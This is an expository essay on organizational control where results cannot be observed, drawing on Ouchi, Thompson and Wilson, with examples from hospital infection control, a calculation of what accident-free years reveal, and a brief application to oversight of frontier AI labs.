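# Organizational control when outputs and outcomes cannot be observed

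## Why the results of some work cannot be seen

Organizational control is how an organization gets its members to work toward its objectives. Organizations need it because their members' aims only partly overlap. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on the subject uses the management scholar William Ouchi's 1979 definition, under which control is any mechanism for managing an organization so that "it moves towards its objectives". This covers more than giving orders. A supervisor exercises control by watching a production line, a sales director by reading the monthly figures and otherwise leaving the staff alone, and a hospital by hiring only nurses who already care about hygiene.

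Managers mostly rely on information about what people do and what results from it. Some work provides little of either. The usual example is knowledge work, where it is often unclear which actions lead to a good result and people can disagree about whether the result was good. Ouchi suggested relying on shared values for such work, one of three modes of control in his theory. Before choosing a mode, a manager has to know what cannot be observed and why.

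### The terms, in one hospital unit

One example is preventing infections in an intensive care unit. Many patients there have a central line, a thin tube that a doctor places in a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria that enter along the tube can cause a bloodstream infection.

The hospital's managers delegate the placing of lines to doctors and nurses. Economists call the party who delegates work the principal and those who do it the agents. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, traced problems in this relationship to two conditions: the parties' goals conflict, and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. These conditions can both arise without bad faith, as when a doctor on a busy night wants the line in quickly and the manager is not in the room. The same party can also hold both roles, as a hospital does when it directs its staff and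 answers to the health ministry that funds it.

Activity, or behavior, is what staff do in the course of their work. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, list five practices that matter for central lines:

- cleaning the hands properly
- disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine
- taking full barrier precautions while inserting the line
- preferring the vein under the collarbone
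- removing any line that the patient no longer needs

The output is the immediate product of this activity, a line that is in the right place and stays clean. The outcome is the change the work is meant to achieve, which here is fewer infections.

An observer can see the activity, and a colleague can inspect the output at the bedside. Measuring the outcome requires laboratory tests, a count over many patients, and some idea of what the count would otherwise have been. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes the same chain from activities to outputs to outcomes, and then to wider impacts, and adds that each step depends on assumptions. For example, staff can follow all five practices and still see infections if the supplier shipped contaminated tubes.

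Writers on control do not all use "output" and "outcome" the same way. Eisenhardt's "outcome-based" contracts include sales commissions, although a sale is strictly an output. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used "output" for the daily activity of government staff.

### Five reasons an outcome may be out of sight

An outcome can be hard to see because it comes late, has many causes, consists of something not happening, can be hidden by someone, or is rare. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

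Suicide prevention is an example of work whose results arrive too late. Rural Health Information Hub's *Evaluation Challenges for Suicide Prevention Programs* gives the lag in US suicide reporting as two years. A county that must decide whether to renew a program's funding after its first year will do so without that year's suicide figures. The figures eventually arrive, but too late for the decisions that organizations use to control work, such as those about pay, promotion and the next contract, and by then the people responsible may have moved on.

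The infection-control case shows that multiple causes can obscure a program's effect even when the results arrive promptly and are not especially rare. A program in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan had reported a large fall in central-line infections. England's health service then tried to repeat it in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, under the name *Matching Michigan*. The repeat appeared to work, with a final rate in adult units of 1.48 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, against 1.4 in Michigan.

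But the English units had joined in stages, so the evaluators could compare units already in the program with units still waiting. Infections fell at the same rate in both groups, and also outside intensive care, where the program did not operate. Dixon-Woods and colleagues explain that the government had been pressing hospitals to reduce infections for years, and that the recommended practices had been official policy since 2007. Of the 17 participating units that the researchers visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little.

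Infections did fall, and the program may have contributed, but its leaders could not tell from the fall alone how much of it they had caused. Evaluators call this the problem of attribution. Solving it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the program. The staged entry in England supplied a rough one. Most managers have no waiting group to compare with, and would have seen only that the rate fell after they acted. Eisenhardt likewise notes that business outcomes depend only partly on what the agent does, because government policy, the economy, competitors and new technology also affect them.

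A further difficulty with safety work is that success means nothing happens. A nurse who removes an unneeded line on Tuesday may prevent an infection on Friday, but nobody can identify the patient who was spared. The organizational theorist Karl Weick called safety a "dynamic non-event". Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *HRO and RE*, a comparison of two schools of safety research, that "dynamic" refers to the constant small adjustments people make in their work and "non-event" to the absence of an accident. These adjustments take effort, but people rarely notice them when the result is safe.

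The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objected to defining safety as a non-event, because nobody knows how to count or even notice one. He proposed treating each activity that goes well as the event instead. If one operation in 10,000 fails, the other 9,999 can then be studied. This gives an overseer something to observe, but it helps more with learning how people do the work than with judging how safe the work is, because a simple tally of successes counts an operation that nearly went wrong the same as one that went well by a wide margin.

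In other cases the result exists and could be known, but someone conceals it. US hospitals report infections to a national system. Payers base financial incentives on the figures, and patients may use them to choose a hospital, so hospitals have reasons to want low numbers. *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) Infection Definitions*, by CDC and CMS, the two federal agencies that collect and use the data, describes reports of how some hospitals kept their numbers low. Some discouraged clinicians from ordering tests for patients with symptoms. Others tested patients without symptoms on admission, so that they could later use a positive result to claim that the patient had arrived with the infection. In some places, reviewers overruled the specialist who had decided to report a case.

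The notice shows how this can happen, but not how often, because the agencies call these reports anecdotal and say they have no evidence of a widespread problem. When nobody orders a test, an auditor has no false entry to find.

The last of the five reasons is rarity. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn when the events that matter hardly ever occur and they have little experience to draw on. Even people who accept this problem in general can read far too much into a clean record, and the arithmetic helps correct that.

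### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose two organizations do the same hazardous work, one with a 1% risk of a serious accident each year and the other with a 2% risk. An overseer sees a ten-year record without an accident but does not know which organization it belongs to. How strongly does the record suggest that it belongs to the safer one?

The safer organization gets through any one year without an accident with probability 0.99, the riskier one with probability 0.98. Assume that the risks stay constant and that the years are independent, so that a quiet year makes the next one neither more nor less likely to be quiet. The probability of *n* quiet years in a row is then 0.99ⁿ for the safer organization and 0.98ⁿ for the riskier one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

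0.99ⁿ / 0.98ⁿ = (0.99 / 0.98)ⁿ ≈ 1.0102ⁿ

An organization with a 99% chance of a quiet year has about a 90.4% chance of a quiet decade (0.99¹⁰), while one with a 98% chance has about an 81.7% chance (0.98¹⁰). A quiet decade is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely at the safer organization. After seeing one, an overseer who began at 50–50 should be about 52.5% confident of looking at the safer organization.

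To find how long a record would give odds of 20 to 1, set the ratio equal to 20 and take logarithms:

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 2.996 / 0.01015 ≈ 295 years

| Quiet years | Chance of such a record at 1% risk | Chance at 2% risk | Odds favoring the safer organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 295 | 5.2% | 0.26% | 20 to 1 |

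The problem in the bottom row is worse than it looks, because even the safer organization has only about a 5% chance of going 295 years without an accident. The overseer would therefore almost never see the record needed to determine which organization is safer. If both go ten years without an accident, their records are identical and the overseer can't use them to distinguish the two.

An overseer learns far more from an accident, which the organization exists to prevent, than from a quiet year. An accident is twice as likely in a year with 2% risk as in one with 1% risk, so a single accident doubles the odds that the organization is the riskier one and offsets the evidence from about 68 quiet years.

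Drug safety researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, warns against concluding that the drug does not cause the effect, and offers the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients had the side effect, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. If the rule is applied to years instead of patients, an overseer needs about 300 years without an event to put the yearly risk below 1% by the same standard. Ten years are too few for the rule, but solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.26, so a decade without an event is compatible with a yearly risk of one in four.

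That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. Ten quiet years are still some evidence of safety, since they are more than 8 times as likely in an organization with a 1% yearly risk as in one with a 20% risk. Such a record can help rule out gross danger, but it cannot distinguish a good organization from a somewhat less good one, which is often what a manager deciding on budgets or promotions wants to know.

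The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that years are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. The risk can change as staff leave, equipment ages and organizations take on more dangerous work, and the early years of a record then no longer reflect the current risk. Several years may also share the same luck, such as a long spell of easy conditions, in which case ten of them provide less information than ten independent years. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded any accident, but people may conceal accidents.

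### Why the question arises for frontier AI labs

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it will apply. The most important outcome here is the absence of a catastrophe. Harm might surface long after a model's release, other companies and governments also affect whether it happens, and the lab itself holds much of the evidence. A lab may have had no serious accident because it did good work, because it was lucky, or because its models were still too weak to do great harm, and a board or regulator cannot tell which from the record alone. The assumption of constant risk is also hard to defend for a company that aims to make each model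 more capable than the last, so an accident-free period with weaker models provides little evidence about the stronger ones that follow.

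## Classifying the task: output, behavior and clan control

When managers cannot see a result, what they should assess instead depends on the work. The sociologist James Thompson gave an early account of this in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He described three tests and argued that the one an assessor can use depends on whether people have a clear standard for a good result and whether they believe they know which actions produce it.

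An efficiency test checks whether the organization got its result at the lowest cost. It requires a clear standard and a good understanding of cause and effect, as in a bottling plant whose managers know what a bottle should cost. If the standard is clear but people do not fully understand what produces the result, nobody can say what the lowest cost would have been, so the assessor has to use an instrumental test, which checks only whether the organization achieved what it wanted. If the standard itself is unclear, the assessor has to rely on a social test, which is based on the opinion of people whose judgment counts, such as others in the same profession.

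According to one of the propositions collected in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), assessors prefer efficiency tests to instrumental tests, and instrumental tests to social tests. They use the weaker tests when they have to.

William Ouchi's later scheme also classifies tasks by knowledge of cause and effect, but it replaces the clarity of the standard with the ability to measure the result. The difference matters for safety work. The county's suicide-prevention program, for example, has a clear standard but no timely measure of its result.

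### A purchasing office and a warehouse

Ouchi (1979) begins *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* by asking why the purchasing department in a large company's parts distribution division needed far fewer employees than the warehouse, although purchasing looks like the harder job. The purchasing department had 22 employees, who had to judge the quality and price of about 100,000 different items a year, bought from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, who stored the items and filled customers' orders.

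In what Ouchi calls a market mechanism, a purchasing officer sends a description of an item to three or four manufacturers and asks each for a price. The officer weighs the quotes against what the company knows of each supplier's honesty and past performance, then places the order. Purchasing staff don't have to study how efficiently a supplier runs its factory, because an inefficient supplier will tend to quote a higher price and lose the order. The supervisor's job is also easier, because the main thing to check is whether the officer kept costs down.

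In the warehouse, "pickers" collect the items for each order and "packers" check and pack them. A foreman watches them work and checks a record of each person's output at the end of the day. He asks people why they are doing a job a certain way, moves them to other jobs and confronts those who cause trouble. Written rules set out what he may demand. Ouchi calls this a bureaucratic mechanism, a term he uses neutrally to mean rules and superiors with the authority to apply them.

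Ouchi then imagines a warehouse manager who tries to use prices instead but ends up creating a hierarchy. The manager has to price every task, although many are partly unique and have no market price. He also has to know when a worker has finished a task properly, so he writes performance standards and appoints supervisors to apply them. When several people work on one task, the supervisors must judge how much each contributed. When a task becomes urgent and nobody knows the right price for it, the supervisors need the power to order someone to do it.

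A price already reflects a comparison, because rival suppliers have bid against one another. With a rule, such as a budget or a production standard, a manager still has to make the comparison by observing the work, putting a value on it and checking that value against the rule, which takes time and staff.

The headcounts illustrate this argument but do not prove it. Most of the 1,400 warehouse employees handle goods, which takes labor however the company supervises it. Purchasing had three managers, about one for every six other employees, while the warehouse had about 150, or one for every eight. The figures therefore do not show that purchasing needed less supervision per person. The market did make it unnecessary to inspect the suppliers, since 22 people could hardly have examined 3,000 manufacturers.

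The warehouse manager uses a third mechanism to control the foreman, whose job is subtler than a picker's. Output schedules and budgets capture only part of that job, but if the manager promotes only workers who are strongly committed to the company's objectives, and maintains that commitment, he can check on them less. Ouchi calls an organization that relies on such commitment a clan. Hospitals rely on commitment even more, because so much of their work involves teams and uncertain results that no audit could isolate what one nurse or doctor contributed, and because both professions learn values as well as skills during their long training.

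These mechanisms overlap in practice. The purchasing officers use a market to deal with suppliers, but their director controls them through employment contracts, orders, performance reviews and a strict rule against accepting gifts.

### What each mechanism needs

Ouchi lists what people must agree on, and what information they must have, for each mechanism to work at all.

| Mechanism | Social requirements | Informational requirements |
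|---|---|---|
| Market | Norm of reciprocity | Prices |
| Bureaucracy | Norm of reciprocity, legitimate authority | Rules |
| Clan | Norm of reciprocity, legitimate authority, shared values and beliefs | Traditions |

A norm of reciprocity means that people expect fair dealing and that the whole community, not only the victim, punishes anyone who cheats. Without it, each party to a sale would have to pay for surveillance and for contracts that cover every way of cheating, and the cost could destroy the market.

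Legitimate authority means that employees accept a superior's right to direct and check their work within some range. An organization with this authority doesn't need a written rule for every event. Ouchi suggests that a fairly small set of rules can cover 90% of events, and superiors can decide the other 10% as they come up.

A clan also needs broad agreement on what counts as proper behavior, because it cannot rely on prices or explicit rules. Its information lies in stories, rituals and customs. Ouchi contrasts a company's accounting system, which a newcomer can consult at once, with the traditions of the US Senate, which a new senator takes years to learn. The accounts are easier to read but leave out much of what matters about a department's performance.

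His most extreme examples of clans are the *hui* and the *tanomoshi*, lending societies among Chinese and Japanese Americans. They lent money to new businesses that no bank would have lent to, without even stating an interest rate. They could do this because birth determined who could join, so lenders knew a borrower's family and could count on relatives to uphold the group's values, conditions that few employers could reproduce.

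The market therefore requires the least social agreement and the most exact information, while the clan requires the most agreement and the least exact information. Bureaucracy requires only moderate amounts of both. Ouchi compares bureaucracy to a catfish, which is clumsy and ugly but can live almost anywhere, and the market and the clan to trout and salmon, which need special waters.

### Ouchi's table

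Markets, bureaucracies and clans are ways of getting people to cooperate. A manager also has to decide what to observe, and Ouchi argues that the only options are employees' behavior and its results. Output control measures and rewards the results and leaves the method to the employee. Behavior control prescribes the method and checks that people follow it. An organization can run either one through a market or a bureaucracy. Clan control is for work where neither output control nor behavior control is possible.

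Two conditions determine which forms of control are possible. One is the ability to measure outputs, a term Ouchi extends to outcomes such as a safe return from the moon. The other is knowledge of the transformation process, or how well the organization understands which actions produce the result it wants. Eisenhardt later called a similar idea task programmability.

| | Perfect knowledge of the transformation process | Imperfect knowledge of the transformation process |
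|---|---|---|
| **High ability to measure outputs** | Behavior or output measurement (Apollo program) | Output measurement (women's boutique) |
| **Low ability to measure outputs** | Behavior measurement (tin can plant) | Ritual and ceremony, "clan" control (research laboratory) |

The boutique sells high fashion, and nobody can write down what makes a good dress buyer, so a manager who prescribed the buyer's choices would be guessing. But the store can measure how far it marked down each buyer's unsold dresses, how quickly the stock sold, and the sales and profit margins. The manager can use those figures to judge the buyer without understanding how the buyer chooses.

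In the tin can plant, engineers know exactly how to turn metal into cans. If the workers and machines follow the right steps, a supervisor can be sure the cans are good without looking at them. The example is a little odd, because a tin can is easy to inspect. Ouchi's reasoning shows that the plant does not need to measure its output, not that it cannot. Canned food would fit the cell better. Testing a sealed can for bacteria means opening it, so a cannery cannot test every can it sells and instead controls the heat and cooking time.

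The Apollo program could in principle have used either form of control. Its planners could specify each step of the journey, and the result was plain, since the capsule either came back or did not. Ouchi's rule for such cases is to take the cheaper option, and at first sight that looks like output control, because checking whether a capsule has returned costs nothing. But a manager who waits for the result learns of a failure when it is too late to prevent it. The cost of failure therefore belongs in the comparison. If monitoring costs *M*, lowers the probability of failure by *d*, and a failure costs *F*, monitoring is worthwhile when

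*M* < *d* × *F*

Suppose monitoring cuts the probability of failure by five percentage points. It is then worth spending up to $50 million to monitor a space mission whose failure would cost $1 billion, even before counting the lives of the crew, but only up to $50 to monitor a batch of cans worth $1,000. Apollo had hundreds of ground controllers watching every step because the loss from a single failure would have been so large.

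Ouchi's assumption that planners knew every step was an idealization. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the controllers had to devise new procedures to get the crew home. Watching the process closely was still useful, because it let them see early that the plan had failed.

"Perfect" knowledge is rare outside examples like these, so a strict reading would put almost every real task in the right-hand column. In practice, knowledge can be treated as perfect if the organization knows enough to prescribe the work and expect the result to follow.

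### When neither can be measured

Ouchi's example for the last cell is the research laboratory of a very large corporation. Nobody can write rules that will lead a scientist to a breakthrough. The company can eventually measure whether a discovery was valuable, but that may take ten, twenty or even fifty years. If managers rewarded scientists based on early results, they might encourage the wrong ones. More generally, Ouchi warns that a control system built on unreliable measurements tends to reward a narrow range of behavior that harms the organization.

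Such a laboratory relies instead on selection and ceremony. It hires a few people whose long education has taught them what scientists are supposed to value. It encourages the customs of their profession, such as giving seminars in which colleagues attack the work, attending meetings of learned societies and publishing in journals. Ouchi argues that these customs, which an outsider may think quaint or wasteful, reward people who show the attitudes likely to lead to success. The rewards remind everyone of the aim "even if they can't tell whether or not they are achieving it".

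The case for clan control has some merit. A seminar audience can spot a missing control group, even though it cannot know whether a project will produce a marketable drug in 2050. Judging people by their values also lets them work in different ways, which is useful when nobody knows the best way. A manager who sees no formal controls and hastily installs some may disrupt customs that were working.

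The argument for clan control proceeds by elimination. Where neither output control nor behavior control can be used, the organization must rely on shared values because nothing else remains. This shows that measurement fails in such cases, but not that shared values succeed.

A laboratory that does not know which actions lead to discoveries may also not know which attitudes do. Habits such as open criticism have a good record in the long history of science, but that is evidence about the profession and may not carry over to one company's customs. Shared values can make people want the right result without giving them the knowledge to get it, so a committed team can spend years on a bad idea.

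The table also leaves out whether people share the organization's goals. The next year, Ouchi (1980) made conflict between their goals and the organization's one of the two main variables in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*. The other was the ambiguity of their performance. Markets can tolerate a lot of goal conflict if performance is easy to measure. Bureaucracies suit moderately high levels of both conflict and ambiguity. Clans can tolerate very ambiguous performance, but only if there is little conflict over goals.

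Whether members share the goal separates two situations that the 1979 table puts in the same cell. If they do, close colleagues can read subtle signs of how well someone is working, even if they could not prove it to an auditor. If they do not, the clan fails because it has no way to catch people who exploit it. Ouchi suggests that the control left may then be "purely ceremonial and symbolic". He calls this speculation and uses school systems as his example, drawing on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Such a system can survive without giving evidence of its performance as long as society accepts its purpose as necessary.

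A visitor could mistake one situation for the other, since both organizations may hold the same seminars, repeat the same mission statement and give out the same awards. To tell them apart, the visitor would need to know whether people pursue the goal when doing so means a personal sacrifice and nobody is checking.

### What studies of control can settle

Ouchi offered the 1979 table as a conceptual scheme, without data to test it. Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018), in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, later combined 120 independent samples from 108 studies to examine whether controls are associated with better performance. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation with performance was 0.24 for output control, 0.26 for behavior control and 0.32 for clan control. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in performance. The three confidence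 intervals overlap, so the evidence that clan control has the strongest correlation is tentative.

These results are mildly encouraging for clans, but they don't show what happens in the last cell. Sihag and Rijsdijk included a study only if it contained a measure of performance, which an organization in that cell lacks. Some of the measures were also self-reported. A project manager may report a strong sense of community and rate the team's work highly because they feel close to the team.

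The evidence fits the rest of the table only partly. *The Effectiveness of Organizational Controls* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2017), an earlier conference paper from the same project, compared types of task. Behavior control was more effective in sales and in developing information systems than in developing new products. That fits Ouchi's view, because the steps that lead to a successful new product are hard to prescribe. But output control was less effective in sales than in the two kinds of development work, although sales are among the easiest results to count. Clan control was equally effective across the types of task, though the table might suggest that it matters most where the others fail. This is a rough test, because broad labels such as "sales" cover many different jobs, but it gives no reason to assume that the table always holds.

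Sihag and Rijsdijk concluded that output, behavior and clan control strengthen one another. They inferred this from how the controls correlated with each other and with performance, because few of the studies had tested combinations directly. The same correlations could appear without any such effect if well-run organizations simply use more of every control. The Cambridge book's *Introduction* reports a later analysis of 310 samples in which some controls reinforced each other and others replaced each other. The table is therefore better for identifying which controls can work for a task than for choosing only one.

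### Placing a task in the table

Ouchi advises designers to assess "each division, department, or task" and decide which form of control to emphasize there. He does not give a step-by-step method, but his argument suggests one:

1. **Name one task and the result it is for.** "Run the intensive care unit" is too broad. "Insert central lines without causing infections" is narrow enough.
2. **Ask whether anyone can measure that result.** The measurement has to arrive before the decision that depends on it, and it has to reflect the work of the people under assessment. If two competent assessors would often disagree about the result, the ability to measure it is low.
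3. **Ask whether the organization knows what produces the result.** A useful check is whether a trained newcomer who followed the prescribed steps would usually succeed. A newcomer to the cannery would, and a newcomer to the boutique probably would not.
4. **Find the cell.** If both kinds of control are possible, compare their costs, and include the cost of a failure that output control would reveal only afterwards.
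5. **If neither is possible, look for evidence that people share the goal.** Without that evidence, the manager knows only that the task is hard to control, and has no grounds yet for relying on a clan.

A task's classification can change. Once a laboratory finds a reliable way to make a compound, the task moves to the left of the table, and the laboratory can hand it to technicians with written instructions.

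Classifying a whole organization at once is a common mistake, because its tasks can call for different kinds of control. Ouchi uses hospitals as an example of work that is very hard to measure, which is fair for much of what doctors and nurses do. But a hospital can control how doctors insert central lines by watching their behavior. A manager often cannot tell from one unit's infection count how careful a particular doctor was, but the unit knows which precautions to take and a colleague can check whether the doctor takes them. The hospital can control glove purchases by comparing prices and inspecting deliveries. When a dying patient's relatives disagree about care, both the right method and the right result may be unclear, so managers who treat all hospital work as routine will write rules for such cases that nobody has reason to trust. Treating all of it as professional judgment would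 needlessly give up control over the central lines. James Q. Wilson later asked similar questions about entire government agencies, an approach that makes the most sense where one kind of task dominates.

The other mistake is to take a detailed rulebook as proof that the organization knows what works. The corporate laboratory could issue a 200-page manual on notebooks, project reviews and seminars, and its scientists could follow every page without discovering anything. Thompson's propositions even suggest that organizations may measure performance by rules because they lack this knowledge. In Nickols's list of the propositions, if an organization knows that it doesn't fully understand cause and effect, and it uses rules to coordinate its units, it judges those units by whether they follow the rules.

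A manager can test a rule by asking how the result would change if staff ignored it. For the cannery's cooking time, the answer is known because food scientists have measured how long bacteria survive at a given temperature. If the only answer is that an auditor would object, the rule may still help people coordinate or show who was responsible, but it is not a reason to classify the task under behavior control.

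## Classifying the organization: production, procedural, craft and coping agencies

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson sorted whole government agencies into four types by asking whether managers can observe their staff's daily activity, his "outputs", and whether they can observe what difference it makes. Fowler (2013), in *States and Federal Environmental Policy*, a dissertation that applies the scheme to state agencies, summarizes it with Wilson's examples:

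| | Managers can see activities | Managers cannot see activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see outcomes** | Production (Internal Revenue Service, Social Security Administration) | Craft (armed forces in wartime) |
| **Managers cannot see outcomes** | Procedural (armed forces in peacetime) | Coping (schools, police departments) |

### Production agencies

Managers at the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, can check what each auditor did and how much tax came in. They can therefore set targets, compare offices and look for cheaper ways to get the same result, which in theory makes this kind of agency the easiest to run.

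Wilson warned that good conditions for management do not guarantee good management. *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an excerpt from his book, describes a Massachusetts driver's license office where the line could stretch around the building and a simple transaction could take 45 minutes. Anyone could see the problem. A McDonald's manager who speeds up the line sells more hamburgers, but the license office's manager could not keep any money the office saved, had to ask the legislature for more clerks, and could expect a shorter line to attract drivers from the Boston office until it was long again.

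The typical failure of production agencies is that staff neglect work the figures leave out. Wilson compared this to Gresham's law, which says that bad coins drive good ones out of circulation, because work with measurable results drives out work whose results nobody can measure. For example, if managers judge tax auditors by the number of cases they close, auditors have a reason to choose simple cases over complicated frauds. Fowler adds that staff who know how managers will judge them may alter the numbers.

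People can also disagree about what an agency should be doing even when it has good figures. A welfare department that pays every claim within 24 hours will almost certainly pay some people who do not qualify. Wilson points out that there is no objective standard for balancing speed and accuracy, so one senator may praise the department for a record that annoys another.

### Procedural agencies

In peacetime, a general can watch soldiers drill, inspect their equipment and read their marksmanship scores, but cannot see whether the training would win a war. Wilson also classed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects US workplaces, as procedural. Its managers can find out which factories an inspector visited and what the inspector wrote down. It is much harder for them to tell whether the visit made anyone safer, because some work-related diseases take decades to appear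 and accidents also depend on employers, workers and machines.

Managers of such agencies watch activity closely partly because it is all they can see and partly to protect themselves from criticism. A manager who lets an inspector depart from the usual method cannot later justify the decision with a good result, but if something goes wrong, critics can point to the departure. Fowler explains that standard operating procedures reduce this risk for both staff and managers. Professional training could in principle guide staff instead, since a good professional puts the client's interest first. But professionals need discretion, which is hard to defend when nobody can tell what it achieved.

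The danger is that how staff do their jobs comes to matter more, in Wilson's words, "than whether doing those jobs produces the desired outcomes". At worst this becomes ritual compliance, in which staff follow a procedure faithfully without evidence that it serves its purpose.

### Craft agencies

When a war begins, the same general can no longer see what most soldiers are doing but can soon learn whether they took a bridge. Wilson's other examples include the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, which brings cases against companies that restrict competition. Its managers can't easily follow each step of a lawyer's investigation, but they know whether the division won the case.

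Managers in craft agencies can judge people by results, but they can't tell from a result how somebody got it. A lawyer can win by hiding evidence, and a soldier can learn where the enemy is by torturing a prisoner. An agency that cares about methods as well as results therefore needs people who will behave properly when nobody is watching. According to Fowler, craft agencies rely on a sense of duty, skills learned in training, and pressure from colleagues to follow the group's norms.

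These norms can fail without the results showing it. A unit that wins by abusing prisoners looks as successful as one that wins fairly, and perhaps more so, until someone reports the abuse. Colleagues may also enforce the wrong norm, such as loyalty to one another, and then the group pressure that managers rely on helps keep the abuse secret.

### Coping agencies

School principals and police chiefs have no reliable way to tell good staff from bad. A principal cannot sit in every classroom, and a class's test scores also reflect the children's families and earlier teachers. A police chief is not present when an officer settles a family quarrel, and the crime rate depends on much besides the police.

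Managers of coping agencies do receive complaints, in which people name a particular employee and often demand a response. Wilson thought such managers would act under the constraints they face, "especially the need to cope with complaints from politically influential constituents". They also have a career incentive to do so. *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013), a blog post by Underbelly, quotes a passage in which Wilson observes that police administrators rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if someone argues persuasively that the department beat a prisoner or ignored a call for help. School administrators likewise tend to keep their jobs when reading scores fall, but may lose them in a fight over a controversial textbook.

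Complaints and scandals can expose real abuses, but they can mislead as a measure of ordinary work. Suppose one officer handles 400 disputes a year and 1% of them lead to a complaint. A colleague who avoids disputes where possible handles only 50, and 4% of those lead to a complaint. The more careful officer will have four complaints and the colleague two. A chief who knew how many disputes each had handled could correct for this, but would still not know how many the colleague had avoided.

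Managers and staff usually come into conflict as a result. Managers limit discretion and judge people by whatever is easy to count, such as tickets written, and staff either try to raise those counts or do whatever helps them cope with the job. An officer who thinks the chief will side with anyone who complains has good reason to do less. In 1989 Wilson offered managers of coping agencies no general solution, though he later proposed substitute measures for police work.

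### Seeing an activity and knowing whether it works

Wilson's table looks much like Ouchi's. Both men asked whether managers can see results, but Wilson also asked whether managers can see what staff do, while Ouchi asked whether anyone knows which actions produce the result.

Police body cameras illustrate the difference between Wilson's scheme and Ouchi's. Once a department buys them, its chief can watch how officers handle a family quarrel, which the chief could not see before, so in Wilson's scheme this part of the work moves from coping toward procedural. Its place in Ouchi's scheme has not changed yet, because a recording of an officer talking to an angry couple does not show whether a different approach would have prevented violence the following week. A researcher might eventually learn that by comparing many recordings with what happened later.

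The difference matters most when managers cannot see outcomes, because they then have no results to fall back on. Combining the two questions gives four situations:

| Can managers see the activity? | Does anyone know what works? | Wilson's type | Ouchi's recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Procedural | Behavior control | Heating sealed cans in a factory |
| Yes | No | Procedural | Clan control | Drilling for a kind of war nobody has fought |
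| No | Yes | Coping | Behavior control | Hand cleaning by a nurse who visits patients at home |
| No | No | Coping | Clan control | Calming a family quarrel |

An agency in the second row could achieve 100% compliance with a rule that did no good, like the corporate laboratory with its 200-page manual. Wilson correctly predicts that managers in such an agency will tend to rely on procedures, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so.

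The visiting nurse presents the opposite problem. The hospital knows that clean hands prevent infections, so Ouchi's table prescribes behavior control, but no supervisor is in the patient's home. The hospital must either find a way to observe the nurse or hire someone it can trust. Behavior control therefore requires managers to know what works and be able to see whether staff do it.

### What the tests found

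Researchers have often used Wilson's types to interpret what agencies do, but few have measured them. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, did so by coding more than 20,000 objectives from US federal agencies' annual performance reports from 2000 to 2012. They counted an objective as observable if an agency's own programs could directly account for meeting it, and as unobservable if success depended on other parties or on social and economic conditions outside the agency's control.

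They used these codes to test Wilson's claim that career officials should be better at running production and craft agencies, where outcomes are easier to see, and political appointees better at running procedural and coping agencies. One possible reason is that visible results can show whether an expert's judgment was sound, while decisions that can't be judged by results are closer to political choices. Resh and Cho found that politicization, in which presidents fill more management posts with their own appointees, lowered performance in craft and production agencies. Vacant appointee posts were associated with lower performance only in agencies that did not fit any of the four types well.

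The first of these findings supports the half of Wilson's claim that concerns career officials. It is also a reason not to treat every agency alike when choosing its leader. But the coding covers only outcomes, so it cannot separate production from craft agencies without further information about what managers can see of the work. It also relies on objectives that agencies wrote themselves, and an agency worried about criticism can choose objectives it is sure to control.

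Fowler tested whether the types predict results, using state agencies that enforce the same federal law on air pollution. Agency staff answered six survey questions, three about outcomes and three about daily work, such as whether each was "observable" and "easily measurable". Fowler averaged each set of answers by state and compared it with the average for all states. Fowler classified an agency as coping if its state was below average on both.

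The outcome was the change in the median air quality index, which rises as the air gets dirtier. Fowler ran four versions of the statistical model, which also took account of factors such as public opinion and spending on the environment. In all four, the index fell further in states with the other types of agency than in states with coping agencies:

| Agency type | Additional fall in the index compared with coping agencies |
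|---|---|
| Craft | 5.4 to 6.7 points |
| Procedural | 4.2 to 5.8 points |
| Production | 3.6 to 5.7 points |

These differences are sizable, since the median change across monitoring sites was a fall of about 4.3 points. They suggest that seeing either the work or its results is better than seeing neither. Production agencies, where both can be seen, had the smallest advantage in every version, so the results do not suggest that seeing both is better still. However, the differences among the three types were mostly small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

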